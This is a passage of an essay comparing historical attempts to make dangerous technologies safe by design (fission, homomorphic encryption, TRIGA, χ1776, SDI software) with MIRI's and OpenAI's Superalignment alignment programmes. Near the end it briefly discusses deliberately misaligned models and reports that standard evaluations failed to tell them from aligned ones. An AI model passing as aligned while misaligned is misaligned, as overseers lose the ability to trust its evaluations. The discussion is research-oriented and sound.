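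Fermi and Szilard could have agreed on the probability of a chain reaction and still disagreed about precautions. Suppose unnecessary precautions do 1 unit of harm and being caught unprepared does 100. With a 10% chance of a chain reaction, doing nothing has an expected harm of 10, so Szilard's policy is better even if Fermi's estimate is right. Fermi was applying the ordinary standard for announcing a discovery, which protects science from false claims. That standard suits a claim that an AI system is safe, but it is the wrong one for deciding whether to take a danger seriously.

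Fermi worked on the problem despite his low estimate. Within weeks he and Szilard were both measuring the neutrons that fission released, and in December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor. He could begin without confidence because the early experiments were cheap and he could soon learn from them whether to continue.

### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

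Many physicists thought an atomic bomb would need an impractical amount of uranium. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, had published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. He had not put numbers into it because physicists knew the quantities only roughly. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* describes how his fellow refugee Otto Frisch asked him, around February 1940, what would happen with a large piece of pure uranium-235, a form that makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium.

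The answer depended mainly on the fission cross-section, which measures how easily a neutron splits a nucleus. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, assumed a value of 10 barns, the unit physicists use for this. A neutron would then travel 2.6 centimetres on average before hitting a nucleus, and a sphere with a radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres, would be critical. At the density they assumed, its mass is

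4/3 × π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 580 grams

Frisch and Peierls rounded this to 600 grams and suggested about one kilogram for a bomb. The true critical mass of a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, more than eighty times their 600-gram estimate. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, calls that estimate a "gross underestimate" and attributes it to the cross-section, which was conjectured and far too high.

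A mistake in the cross-section has a large effect because the radius is inversely proportional to it, and the mass depends on the cube of the radius. The real value is about 1.2 barns. Correcting that alone would multiply the mass by (10/1.2)³, or about 580, and give roughly 350 kilograms. The true figure is lower partly because uranium is denser than they assumed, and partly because some neutrons bounce off nuclei and stay inside the sphere longer, which they ignored.

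Frisch and Peierls argued that no other weapon could match an atomic bomb and that Britain should build one as a counter-threat, even if it never used it. In response, the British government set up a committee to investigate. By July 1941 the committee had raised the estimate of the critical mass to about 11 kilograms but still thought a bomb was feasible. Its report helped persuade the Americans to make a serious attempt to build one.

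This looks like a case of Hirschman's Hiding Hand, since underestimating the difficulty may have got the project started. Nobody can know whether the British would have gone ahead if the memorandum had said 50 kilograms. But the eightyfold error mattered less than its size suggests, because Frisch and Peierls were right that the bomb would need kilograms rather than many tonnes. Confidence based on an explicit calculation is also easier to correct than confidence based on a feeling, and other physicists could replace the guessed cross-section once they had measured it.

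### Why Germany did not attempt a bomb

German physicists began studying fission for the military in 1939, earlier than the British committee. But in early 1942 the German army decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb, and the scientists continued with small reactor experiments. Historians disagree about why:

- **Unwillingness.** Thomas Powers argued in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, deliberately discouraged the government from trying.
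- **A scientific mistake.** Paul Lawrence Rose argued in 1998 that Heisenberg misunderstood the physics and thought a bomb would need tonnes of uranium-235.
- **A judgement about time.** Mark Walker argued in 1989 that officials and scientists reasonably concluded that nobody could build a bomb soon enough to affect the war.

Some of the best evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German scientists in 1945 and secretly recorded them. When the prisoners heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. That evening he explained to Hahn why he thought a bomb would need a tonne or more of uranium-235. This is hard to reconcile with Powers's view, since if Heisenberg had been hiding the right answer, he would presumably have known it.

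But at Farm Hall, Hahn asked Heisenberg why he used to say that a bomb needed 50 kilograms, and a German army report from February 1942 had estimated between 10 and 100 kilograms. So at least some people in the project had roughly the right number when the army made its decision, which weakens Rose's explanation. Walker's explanation fits best, though there could have been several motives. Heisenberg said at Farm Hall that in 1942 they would not have had the courage to ask the government for 120,000 workers.

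His colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested the same evening that they hadn't built a bomb because, on principle, they hadn't wanted to. Hahn said he didn't believe it. Weizsäcker offered this explanation within hours of the news, and it presented a defeat as a moral choice, so it may well be motivated reasoning. Robert Jungk's *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* later brought it to a wide public.

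If Walker is right, the Germans accepted that a bomb was possible and doubted only that anyone could make one in time. They were nearly right, because even after spending about $2 billion, the Americans did not test their first bomb until two months after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Allies believed a bomb was possible, but they worked hard on it largely because they also feared, wrongly, that Germany was close to building one first.

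### Computing on encrypted data

Many cryptographers doubted that fully homomorphic encryption was possible, but researchers eventually found a way to do it. This kind of encryption lets other people do any computation on data without decrypting it. With ordinary encryption, a company can store your files without being able to read them, but it can't search them or add up the figures in them either. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos asked in 1978 whether a scheme without this limit could exist.

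They already had half of what they needed, which was a way to multiply encrypted numbers. The RSA method, which Rivest and Adleman had just invented with Adi Shamir, encrypts a number *m* by raising it to a fixed power *e* and keeping the remainder after division by a large number. Since *m*ᵉ × *n*ᵉ = (*mn*)ᵉ, anyone can multiply two encrypted numbers without knowing the originals. Other schemes soon allowed addition. A scheme that allows both can run any program on encrypted data, because a program can be broken down into a long series of additions and multiplications. But every attempt to combine the two failed or was too limited to be useful.

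Craig Gentry, a doctoral student at Stanford, constructed the first plausible scheme for fully homomorphic encryption in 2009. People later described the mood before then as very gloomy. According to *A First Glimpse of Cryptography's Holy Grail*, many cryptographers had thought the goal impossible. The MacArthur Foundation's *Craig Gentry* says much the same, and Hayes (2012) recalls that people had long viewed the idea as a fantasy. Schneier wrote in *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough* that he had never expected to see such a scheme.

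These are memories, and they may exaggerate the earlier pessimism, since a solution is more impressive if everyone had thought it impossible. Specialists wrote about the problem in milder terms before it was solved. In 2007 Ostrovsky and Skeith called it one of the central problems in cryptography and said nobody knew whether such a scheme existed. Dan Boneh, Eu-Jin Goh and Kobbi Nissim had also recently found a scheme that allowed any number of additions and one multiplication. So many researchers probably had doubts, but the field had not formally declared the problem hopeless.

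The main evidence for doubt was a partial impossibility result from 1996. In *Algorithms for Black-Box Fields and their Application to Cryptography*, Boneh and Lipton showed that anyone could break a certain kind of fully homomorphic scheme much faster than by trying every possibility. The attack works only if the attacker can tell whether two encrypted numbers are equal. If a number always looks the same when encrypted, the attacker can do this by comparing the encrypted versions.

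According to a footnote, the attack fails against schemes that add randomness so that the same number looks different each time it is encrypted. Cryptographers had known since the early 1980s that a secure scheme has to do this, because otherwise an eavesdropper who suspects that a message says "yes" or "no" can encrypt both words and see which one matches. So the result ruled out only schemes that cryptographers already had good reason to avoid, much as Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking programs that are designed to be easy to check.

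Something similar happened with program obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that people can run it but can't learn its secrets. Gentry explains in *Computing on the edge of chaos* that Boaz Barak and colleagues proved no method can do this for every program. The simplest example is a program that prints its own code, which reveals everything however well someone scrambles it. But they also defined a weaker goal. If two programs of equal size do exactly the same thing, nobody should be able to tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Cryptographers knew from the proof to give up on the stronger goal, and in 2013 they found the first plausible way to achieve the weaker one, which turned out to be very useful.

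### How Gentry did it

Boneh, who had helped prove the partial impossibility result, became Gentry's supervisor. Green (2025), in *The Quest For the "Holy Grail of Cryptography"*, reports that Boneh offered an "instant Ph.D." to any student who could show that fully homomorphic encryption was possible. He could make this offer without thinking success was likely. He knew that many people had failed, since he later compared the feat, in Stanford Engineering's *Craig Gentry wins dissertation award*, to climbing Everest.

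Gentry's approach hides data by adding small random errors, or noise. A later version by Marten van Dijk, Gentry and two colleagues uses only whole numbers, so a toy example can show how it works. Let the secret key be 1,001. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, take a multiple of 1,001, add a small random even number, and then add the 0 or 1:

- 1 becomes 5 × 1,001 + 6 + 1 = 5,012.
- 0 becomes 8 × 1,001 + 8 + 0 = 8,016.

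To decrypt a number, the key holder divides it by 1,001 and checks whether the remainder is odd, which means 1, or even, which means 0. Here the remainders are 7 and 8, so the numbers decrypt correctly to 1 and 0. Someone without the key can add the encrypted numbers to get 13,028. This leaves a remainder of 15, so it decrypts to 1, the correct sum. The product of the encrypted numbers leaves a remainder of 7 × 8 = 56, so it decrypts to 0, the correct product.

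Multiplying that product by itself should give a remainder of 56 × 56 = 3,136, but this is larger than the key, so dividing by the key leaves only 133. Because 133 is odd, the answer comes out as 1 when it should be 0. The noise has grown too large and destroyed the message. A real key is far longer, which delays the problem but doesn't remove it.

Decrypting the data and encrypting it again would clear the noise, but the company doing the computation doesn't have the key. Gentry's solution was to encrypt the noisy data a second time and give the company an encrypted copy of the key. The company can then run the decryption as a computation on encrypted data, which removes the inner layer of encryption and leaves the outer one. This computation adds some noise, but if decryption is simple enough, the result is less noisy than the original data, and the company can repeat the process as many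 times as it likes. Gentry simplified the decryption step until this worked.

He was ambitious but doubted his own breakthroughs. He told Green that most mathematical breakthroughs turn out to be flawed, so when he thinks he has made one, he enjoys it for an evening and looks for the flaw in the morning. The flaw is sometimes fatal but sometimes leads somewhere new. This habit let him work on a problem that had defeated many people without fooling himself about his progress. He also risked little, because a student who fails at one thesis topic can usually choose another.

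### What changed once people knew it was possible

Gentry's result had a much clearer effect on other researchers than anyone's earlier optimism. Hayes reports that refinements and new ideas followed rapidly. *A First Glimpse of Cryptography's Holy Grail* describes most cryptographers as newly convinced that several undiscovered schemes of this kind must exist. One reader of Schneier's post wrote that looking for practical versions had previously been "a fools errand" and predicted that people would now do it. This suggests that disbelief had kept some people away.

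The news of Hiroshima had a similar effect on Heisenberg. Eight days after he heard the bomb existed, he gave his fellow prisoners a lecture with a much better account of how it worked. In both cases, people made faster progress once they knew a solution existed. They no longer had to wonder whether to look for one, and could concentrate on how someone had done it. But their confidence came from evidence, so these cases give little support to the idea that researchers should talk themselves into optimism before they have any evidence.

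Experts can remain too pessimistic even after such a discovery. In 2009 Schneier called Gentry's scheme completely impractical, repeated Gentry's own estimate that it would make an encrypted web search about a trillion times slower, and doubted that the uses IBM promised would arrive in his lifetime. By 2025, according to Green, operations on encrypted data were between a thousand and a million times slower than ordinary ones. The figures describe different tasks, and Green was writing for a technology company's magazine and interviewing people who sell the technology. The improvement is still enormous, though most basic uses would need another hundredfold speedup.

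Gentry points out that most cryptographers bet their careers on strong cryptography being possible, though nobody has proved that it is. They handle this uncertainty by stating exactly which mathematical problems they assume to be hard and letting everyone else try to solve them. An alignment researcher who wanted to bet on a safe design in the same way would have to state which assumptions it relies on and give others the means and a reason to attack them.

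## Earlier attempts to make a dangerous technology safe by design

A student whose encryption scheme fails can start again, and nobody gets hurt. People who work with dangerous technology have less room for mistakes, and some of them have tried to build safety in from the start. Physicists did this with a reactor in the 1950s and biologists with a bacterium in the 1970s. In the 1980s, American officials wanted computer scientists to write software that would work the first time anyone used it in a nuclear war, which was a harder task.

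### A reactor for school children

In the summer of 1956, a new company in San Diego called General Atomic (now General Atomics) brought physicists together to think about reactors. Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, led the team working on safety. Freeman Dyson, a member of that team, recalled that Teller would call a reactor safe only if a crowd of school children could do whatever they liked in the control room and it still couldn't blow up.

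The team turned this into a requirement that engineers could check. If someone suddenly pulled out all the control rods, which hold the reaction back by absorbing neutrons, the reactor had to settle at a steady power without melting its fuel.

That is difficult because chain reactions grow quickly. Suppose each generation of neutrons is 0.1% larger than the last, and there are 20,000 generations a second. The power would grow about sevenfold in a tenth of a second and, if nothing stopped it, almost 500 millionfold in a second. No operator could react in time, and Teller's team did not want to rely on a machine that might break.

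Dyson's solution, which he called the warm neutron effect, depends on the speed of the neutrons. Slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235 than fast ones, but new neutrons are fast. Most reactors slow them down by letting them collide with the hydrogen in cooling water. If the power suddenly rises, the fuel gets hot first and the water heats up only later, so it goes on slowing neutrons just as well as before. The team therefore put much of the hydrogen inside the fuel, by mixing the uranium with zirconium hydride, a solid compound of zirconium and hydrogen. The reactor then limits a surge as follows:

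1. Someone pulls out the control rods, and more uranium nuclei split.
2. The fuel heats up. The hydrogen is part of the fuel, so it heats up at almost the same moment.
3. The hot hydrogen atoms vibrate more strongly. A slow neutron that hits one can gain speed instead of losing it.
4. The faster neutrons split fewer nuclei, and more of them escape into the surrounding water, which absorbs some of them.
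5. Each generation of neutrons is now smaller than it would have been in cold fuel, so the power stops rising and falls.

In a typical reactor of this kind, each degree of heating reduces the growth per generation by about 0.01 percentage points. If pulling out the rods would make each generation 1.5% larger than the last, warming the fuel by about 150 degrees, which it can easily withstand, cancels the increase.

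General Atomic called the reactor TRIGA and had a prototype running in 1958. The company could test the safety claim by deliberately causing the accident. According to General Atomics' *TRIGA® Advantages*, the prototype was licensed first for 10 kilowatts and later for 250, but its power could safely jump to over 1,000 megawatts and return to a safe level within milliseconds. A surge of 1,000 megawatts lasting a hundredth of a second releases only as much energy as the reactor produced in 40 seconds at 250 kilowatts.

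General Atomics sells TRIGA reactors, so it has a reason to praise them. But this claim is easy to check, because many universities own a TRIGA and regularly pulse it. The company's *TRIGA® History* counts 66 of the reactors in 24 countries.

Teller's team had a demanding safety goal before it knew how to meet it, so confidence that a safe design existed probably helped. It led physicists to look for a law of nature that would keep a reactor safe instead of settling for better alarms. The team also had a good way to filter out bad ideas. Scientific American's *The future of nuclear power* describes how someone, usually Teller, came up with ten ideas a day, most of which sounded crazy. The others, usually Dyson, patiently worked through them to find the good ones.

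### Why large reactors remained dangerous

The TRIGA's success did not make nuclear power safe, because a large reactor can melt even after its chain reaction has stopped. Splitting uranium leaves radioactive fragments that go on producing heat as they decay, and warming the neutrons does not reduce this heat. Just after shutdown, it is roughly 7% of the reactor's previous power. For a 250-kilowatt TRIGA, that is about 17 kilowatts, which a pool of water can easily absorb. A large power station's reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so it still has to get rid of about 200 megawatts after shutdown.

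This heat caused the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. In both cases the chain reaction had already stopped, but the fuel melted because it lost its cooling. Most large reactors also slow down automatically as their fuel heats up, through a different physical effect, so they already have some of the protection Teller wanted. Chernobyl exploded in 1986 partly because its design lacked that protection overall. At low power, losing cooling water sped up the reaction.

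Larger reactor cores are harder to cool. A core twice as large in every dimension, run at the same power per litre, produces eight times as much heat but has only four times the surface to lose it through. The TRIGA also runs in cool water, which is fine for research but can't drive a turbine. A power reactor has to run much hotter, and zirconium hydride starts to lose its hydrogen if it gets too hot.

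Engineers have since applied the same approach to decay heat. General Atomics (2026) traces a gas-cooled power reactor at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, to the same summer of 1956. Reactors like it use fuel that withstands very high temperatures, and decay heat can escape without pumps if the reactor is small enough. In 2023, Chinese engineers cut off the cooling to two 200-megawatt gas-cooled reactors, and both cooled down by themselves. But each produces less than a tenth of the heat of a large conventional reactor, which is the kind utilities have mostly preferred.

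Teller's requirement was precise, his team could test it, and a known physical mechanism supported it. But the requirement left out decay heat, which hardly mattered in such a small reactor. A requirement for AI could have the same fault. If a method keeps a small model safe partly because the model is too weak to do much damage, tests on small models won't show what happens with a more capable one.

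### A bacterium that could not survive outside the laboratory

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut and join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that the work might create a new disease. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the fear that a common bacterium carrying the wrong gene could spread cancer. Scientists voluntarily paused the riskier experiments and met in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, to agree on rules.

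Their favourite research organism, *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), made the problem worse. It was easy to grow and reproduced quickly, but *Asilomar Case Summary* notes that it is also very widespread. It lives in the human gut, so a dangerous version might colonise anyone who spilled it.

People and equipment can fail even in laboratories with sealed rooms and strict procedures. According to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*, the geneticist Roy Curtiss suggested turning the standard research strain of bacteria into a mutant that would quickly destroy itself if it escaped, and he volunteered to make it.

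People at Asilomar seem to have thought this would take weeks, but it took Curtiss's group more than a year. They had made the strain by 27 September 1976, when they applied for a patent, and they named it χ1776 for the bicentennial of American independence. *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, a later patent from the same application, lists twelve related strains.

*E. coli* makes its own diaminopimelic acid (DAP), which it needs for its cell wall. Curtiss removed this ability. If the altered bacterium can't get DAP from its surroundings, it keeps growing but can't extend its wall, and eventually bursts. Human cells don't make DAP, but scientists can keep the bacterium alive in the laboratory by adding DAP to its food.

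But some of the mutants survived by surrounding themselves with colanic acid, a sticky substance that could hold a cell together after its wall had failed. Curtiss's group had to remove their ability to make it. The group also made the strain dependent on thymine, a component of DNA. Curtiss knew why the mutants should die, but only experiments could reveal that colanic acid would keep some of them alive.

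He also had to stop the bacteria from regaining their lost abilities. Suppose one cell in ten million regains an ability through a chance mutation. A litre of dense culture contains about a trillion cells, so 100,000 of them would regain it. If two separate mutations have to reverse in the same cell, the chance falls to one in 100 trillion, and the litre would probably contain no such cell. *Modified microorganisms* recommends this double protection, or deleting a stretch of DNA so that a small mutation can't restore it.

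### How safe and how useful the strain was

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, set biologists a target that no more than about one cell in 100 million should survive conditions meant to kill the bacteria. A litre of dense culture could still contain 10,000 survivors, so a strain could meet the standard without being perfectly safe. But researchers could measure whether a strain met it before putting anything dangerous inside.

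Containment can be less reliable in an animal than in a dish. *Genetic Entanglement Enables Ultrastable Biocontainment in the Mammalian Gut*, a 2025 paper on a newer way of containing engineered DNA, reports an escape rate below one in ten billion in laboratory conditions, a hundred times lower than the NIH guideline. After the bacteria had passed through mice, the estimated rate was one in ten million, at least a thousand times higher. Curtiss's strain did well on this point because it could not colonise the guts of mammals, even with no other microbes to compete with.

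In 1978 researchers at Harvard used the strain to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. *Safety by design*, a 2023 review, reports that even industry used it. But the weaknesses that made the strain safe also made it hard to use. Bile, which acts like a detergent, kills it, so traces of soap on badly rinsed glassware could kill it too. Scientists eventually went back to strains that were easier to work with.

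By then they had less reason to worry. Curtiss came to believe that experiments with K-12, the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, were harmless, and according to the National Library of Medicine, he asked the NIH to relax its rules for them. Motivated reasoning is an unlikely explanation because he was arguing against the need for his own invention, though looser rules would also have been convenient for him and his colleagues. Decades of use without a known disaster suggest that he was right.

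Curtiss showed that a safe design was possible, and he found one soon enough for it to be useful. Getting researchers to keep using it was harder. If K-12 had turned out to be dangerous, its convenience would have been a serious problem, because researchers would have been constantly tempted to switch back to it.

*Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA* credits Curtiss's group with the first *E. coli* strain made to depend on added nutrients for safety. The method outlasted that strain, and *Engineered Escherichia coli as a microbial cell factory for intracellular protein delivery*, a 2026 review, still counts nutrient dependence among the most widely used ways to contain engineered bacteria.

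### Why David Parnas resigned

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, would use weapons on the ground and in orbit to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Software would have to detect the attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether it had hit.

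David Parnas, a leading software researcher, had worked for years on programs for military aircraft and had no objection to weapons research. He recalled in *SDI* (1988) that the organisation running the programme invited him in May 1985 to join a panel on this software for $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June and submitted eight essays explaining why.

Parnas (1985) argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the defense system's software. Engineers can trust a bridge partly because small changes have small effects. A bridge that holds ten tonnes and eleven tonnes will also hold ten and a half. A program can fail on an input of 10.5 even if it works on 10 and 11, so its programmers have to consider many more cases. A program with 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 10³⁰ possible states, and testing a billion of them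 every second would take about 40 trillion years.

Large programs work anyway because people use them, find the errors and fix them. Parnas had seen programmers travel to Navy ships by helicopter to do this, and he mentioned trucks in Vietnam with debugging notes on the walls. Nobody could do the same for the missile-defence software. Testing it under realistic conditions would take a nuclear war, which would be over in an hour or so, too soon to fix the errors. The programmers would also have to guess what Soviet missiles and decoys looked like, and the Soviets could change them on the day of the attack. Some of the computers running the software might already have been destroyed.

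Parnas rejected mathematical proof as a solution. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. Even if someone could write a proof for a far larger program, it would show only that the program met its specification, and nobody knew enough about the attack to write a correct specification.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objected in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. He was right, but Parnas had not claimed otherwise. His main complaint was that nobody could say what the program should do. A better method of proof would not solve that problem, just as it would not tell alignment researchers how to specify "causes no serious harm".

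Parnas wrote that he couldn't build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he didn't expect another twenty years of research to change that. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, other scientists thought he had been too hasty, since the panel's job was to look for solutions while the idea was still developing. That is a reasonable objection to his forecast, but he also gave specific reasons that the panel could answer.

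Parnas was just as worried about people who agreed with him and kept quiet. Several people told him they knew that nobody could build the software, but wanted the programme to continue because it might pay for good research. He asked whether that was honest, since the public was paying for a defence against missiles. He also thought the officials choosing the projects did not understand what they were buying. Fleisher's entomologist can defend a theory she doesn't believe because her colleagues know how to interpret her, but taxpayers had no way of knowing that some of the experts working on the programme expected it to fail.

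### The Eastport group's answer

The rest of the panel, which became known as the Eastport Study Group, met for 17 days that summer and reached the opposite conclusion. Its report, *Summer Study 1985* (1985), said the necessary software was within reach of technology that could exist within several years. But the report also called software and communications the programme's most important problem, and it agreed with Parnas that the software would contain errors, that nobody could test the full system short of a war, and that new programming techniques would not be enough.

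They thought the contractors had made the problem harder than necessary. The contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated software as something they could add at the end. Their plans depended on every part of the system sharing information about every object in the sky, so an error in one place could spread everywhere.

The Eastport group proposed many small battle groups, each with its own sensors and weapons, that could fight largely on their own. A central command would give them only general orders. Without tight coordination, two battle groups might waste shots on the same missile, but the panel estimated that such coordination improved performance by only about 20%. It thought giving up that improvement was worthwhile to get a system that people could test in parts.

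The group compared this with America's nuclear missiles, which nobody has tested all at once either. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners assume that about 80% would do so in a war, because one missile's failure doesn't usually cause another's. By the same reasoning, 1,000 interceptors that work independently and hit 80% of the time would almost certainly hit between 760 and 840 targets.

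This argument is weak because battle groups may not fail independently. They would probably run similar software, and a shared error could defeat them all at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the interceptors' software contains an error that appears only in a real attack, perhaps because it can't recognise a new decoy. Then there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 miss, and no number of separate tests against the old decoys would reveal the error. Writing different software for different groups would help, but the programmers would all rely on the same guesses about Soviet weapons.

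Parnas and the Eastport group were also judging different goals. Parnas took Reagan at his word and asked whether people could be highly confident that the defence would work. The Eastport group wanted a defence good enough to make a Soviet planner doubt that an attack would succeed. A defence able to stop 90% of 10,000 warheads might well have deterred that planner, but 1,000 would still have got through if the Soviets had attacked. The group admitted that the problem was "imprecisely posed", but considered this healthy at such an early stage because it left researchers free to explore. That is fair for research, but the imprecision also let people call the software feasible without agreeing on what it had to do.

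### What became of the programme

Congress asked its own technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, to settle the question, and they mostly sided with Parnas. The office's *SDI* (1988) found a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically, losing at least 90% of its performance, the first time it was used in a real war. It noted that large systems such as the telephone network had become dependable only after long use and many corrections. The advisory panel included both Parnas and Charles Seitz, a leading member of the Eastport group, though the office alone was responsible for the findings.

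SDI officials replied that adequate testing would be possible and that the military had deployed other systems without testing them completely, including the Minuteman missile and the Navy's AEGIS ship defence. These examples support their case less than they seem to, because Minuteman crews did not have to recognise unfamiliar targets, and sailors could practise with AEGIS and improve it between battles.

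Nobody found out who was right about the software. In February 1992, *Strategic Defense Initiative*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, still described the design as unsettled and the battle-management software as a technical challenge. In May 1993, Defense Secretary Les Aspin announced the end of the Star Wars era and gave priority to defending troops against shorter-range missiles. GAO (1993) put the cost by then at over $30 billion. The Army historian Sharon Watkins Lang (2018), in *SMDC History*, attributes Aspin's decision to the collapse of the Soviet Union, so the decision is poor evidence that Parnas was right.

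The vague goal made it hard to judge whether the money had been well spent. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that after ten years the programme had not deployed any new weapons, yet its supporters believed it had achieved Reagan's goal. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023) reprints an article in which two of the programme's former directors set out the benefits of the investment. The programme's research contributed to later missile defences, including the few dozen interceptors that now protect the United States against a small attack, but those interceptors are much more modest than what Reagan asked for.

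Confidence helped SDI attract money, as it did for LawZero, but SDI still needed a way to check the result. The programme had an uncertain goal, no realistic test, and no mechanism that would limit a software error the way hot hydrogen limits a power surge. The Eastport group's independent battle groups came closest to such a mechanism, but the panel could not show that they would actually be independent.

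### The seven cases compared

Early confidence was a poor guide to success. Hilbert and the founders of AI were very confident but did not reach their goals, while Fermi at first thought a chain reaction unlikely and later built a reactor. A known mechanism and the chance to test it seem to have mattered more, though seven famous cases can't establish a rule.

Alignment is currently closest to SDI, because nobody has stated the goal exactly or can rehearse the situation that matters most. But AI developers can test each generation of models before they build the next, whereas SDI's programmers could not have tested their software in real nuclear attacks of increasing size. How much this helps depends on whether the next generation fails in the same ways as the last.

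| Case | Initial confidence | Grounds for it | Chance to test before relying on it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's programme | Very high | Consistency proofs for limited systems | Good: others could prove the goals impossible | Impossible as planned, but led to much of the theory of computation |
| Early AI | Very high | A program that proved theorems in logic | Good: anyone could watch a computer play chess | Chess champion thirty years late |
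| Fission | Low for Fermi, high for Frisch and Peierls | Known physics with some guessed quantities | Good: cheap early experiments | Reactor in 1942, bomb in 1945 |
| Homomorphic encryption | Low among many experts | Schemes that could add or multiply, but not do both freely | Good: others could check the proofs and attack the scheme | First plausible scheme in 2009, still slow |
| TRIGA reactor | High | Hot hydrogen in the fuel limits the reaction | Very good: operators could cause a surge on purpose | Safe small reactors, but no solution to decay heat in large ones |
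| χ1776 | High, with a short timetable | Bacteria burst without a nutrient they can't make | Good in the laboratory, harder in the gut | Worked, but later than hoped, and scientists switched to easier strains |
| SDI software | High among officials, very low for Parnas | Expected advances in computing and a simpler architecture | Poor: only parts and simulations | Cancelled before anyone built the full system |

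## What AI safety researchers predicted and what happened

AI safety researchers have started several ambitious programmes since 2000. They often said how confident they were, and some named a date. Nobody has yet produced a design that gives good reason to trust a superhuman system, so none of these programmes has reached its main goal. But some have ended or changed direction, and enough time has passed to check some of the smaller forecasts.

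### MIRI's search for mathematical foundations

By 2014, researchers at Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, were studying the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. They thought nobody could trust a superintelligent system without first understanding in theory what it ought to do. They set no deadline, and Yudkowsky had already declined to estimate the chance of success.

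In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published MIRI's best-known result, logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. For example, a digit of pi that nobody has calculated is already determined, but a sensible person would still put the chance that it is a 7 at about 10%. Garrabrant's algorithm treats such probabilities as prices. If the price were 5 cents for a ticket that pays $1 when a digit is a 7, a trader who bought tickets for digit after digit would get rich. The algorithm adjusts its prices so that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. Its price for later digits therefore settles near 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict them.

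This was an advance in mathematics, but the algorithm is far too slow to use and doesn't provide a way to align a neural network. In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research, most of which it kept private. It hoped to build capable AI on foundations that people could understand, without the trial and error that developers use to train neural networks. In December 2020 Soares, then MIRI's director, reported that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

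In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Soares made this argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

MIRI's leaders deserve credit for giving up a method they had invented and saying so publicly. But the method's failure is weak evidence about other people's methods, because MIRI had avoided the neural networks that other researchers were trying to align. MIRI also kept the research secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the idea was bad or the team was too small.

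### Superalignment's four years

OpenAI was much more confident. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI acknowledged that success wasn't guaranteed but said it was optimistic.

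Leike explained the plan that month in an interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The team would build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence. He wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques could make such a system trustworthy, and to have mostly finished the system by mid-2026, leaving a year to work on aligning superintelligence. If AI progressed too slowly for this schedule, he expected the work to take longer, but he also expected the team to have more time.

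He wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the work because the work left to people limits how much they can produce. If AI instantly does a fraction *f* of the work, people can produce 1/(1 − *f*) times as much. That is five times as much when AI does 80% of the work and a hundred times as much when it does 99%.

Leike was optimistic because researchers had many good ideas they hadn't yet tried rigorously, and could measure whether those ideas worked. In a result from December 2023, for example, the team used a weak model's answers, including its mistakes, to train a much stronger one. If the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 80% after learning from correct answers but 75% after learning from the weak model, then the strong model has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, or 75% of the gap. In the team's language tests, GPT-4 performed at roughly the level of GPT-3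 or GPT-3.5 after learning from a model like GPT-2. This is encouraging for people who will have to supervise systems smarter than themselves, but measuring the gap requires correct answers, which nobody will have for superhuman work.

In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, OpenAI dissolved the team. Sutskever had left after joining the board's failed attempt to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Leike resigned the same week, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that the team never got the promised 20%. Leike then joined Anthropic.

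The team's end is weak evidence about whether alignment is solvable in four years, because OpenAI stopped the attempt after less than one. It is better evidence of what optimism can secure, since OpenAI's confidence led it to publicly promise resources, but people with other priorities still decided whether to keep that promise. Leike had told Filan that the team would have to tell the public if it missed its goal, but after OpenAI dissolved the team, nobody was left to do so.

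Leike said he worried more that nobody would know how aligned systems were than that they wouldn't be aligned enough. He wanted to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether the team's tests could tell them from aligned ones. This part of the plan has since become more important. The standard evaluations that Apollo Research examined in 2026 failed this kind of test.
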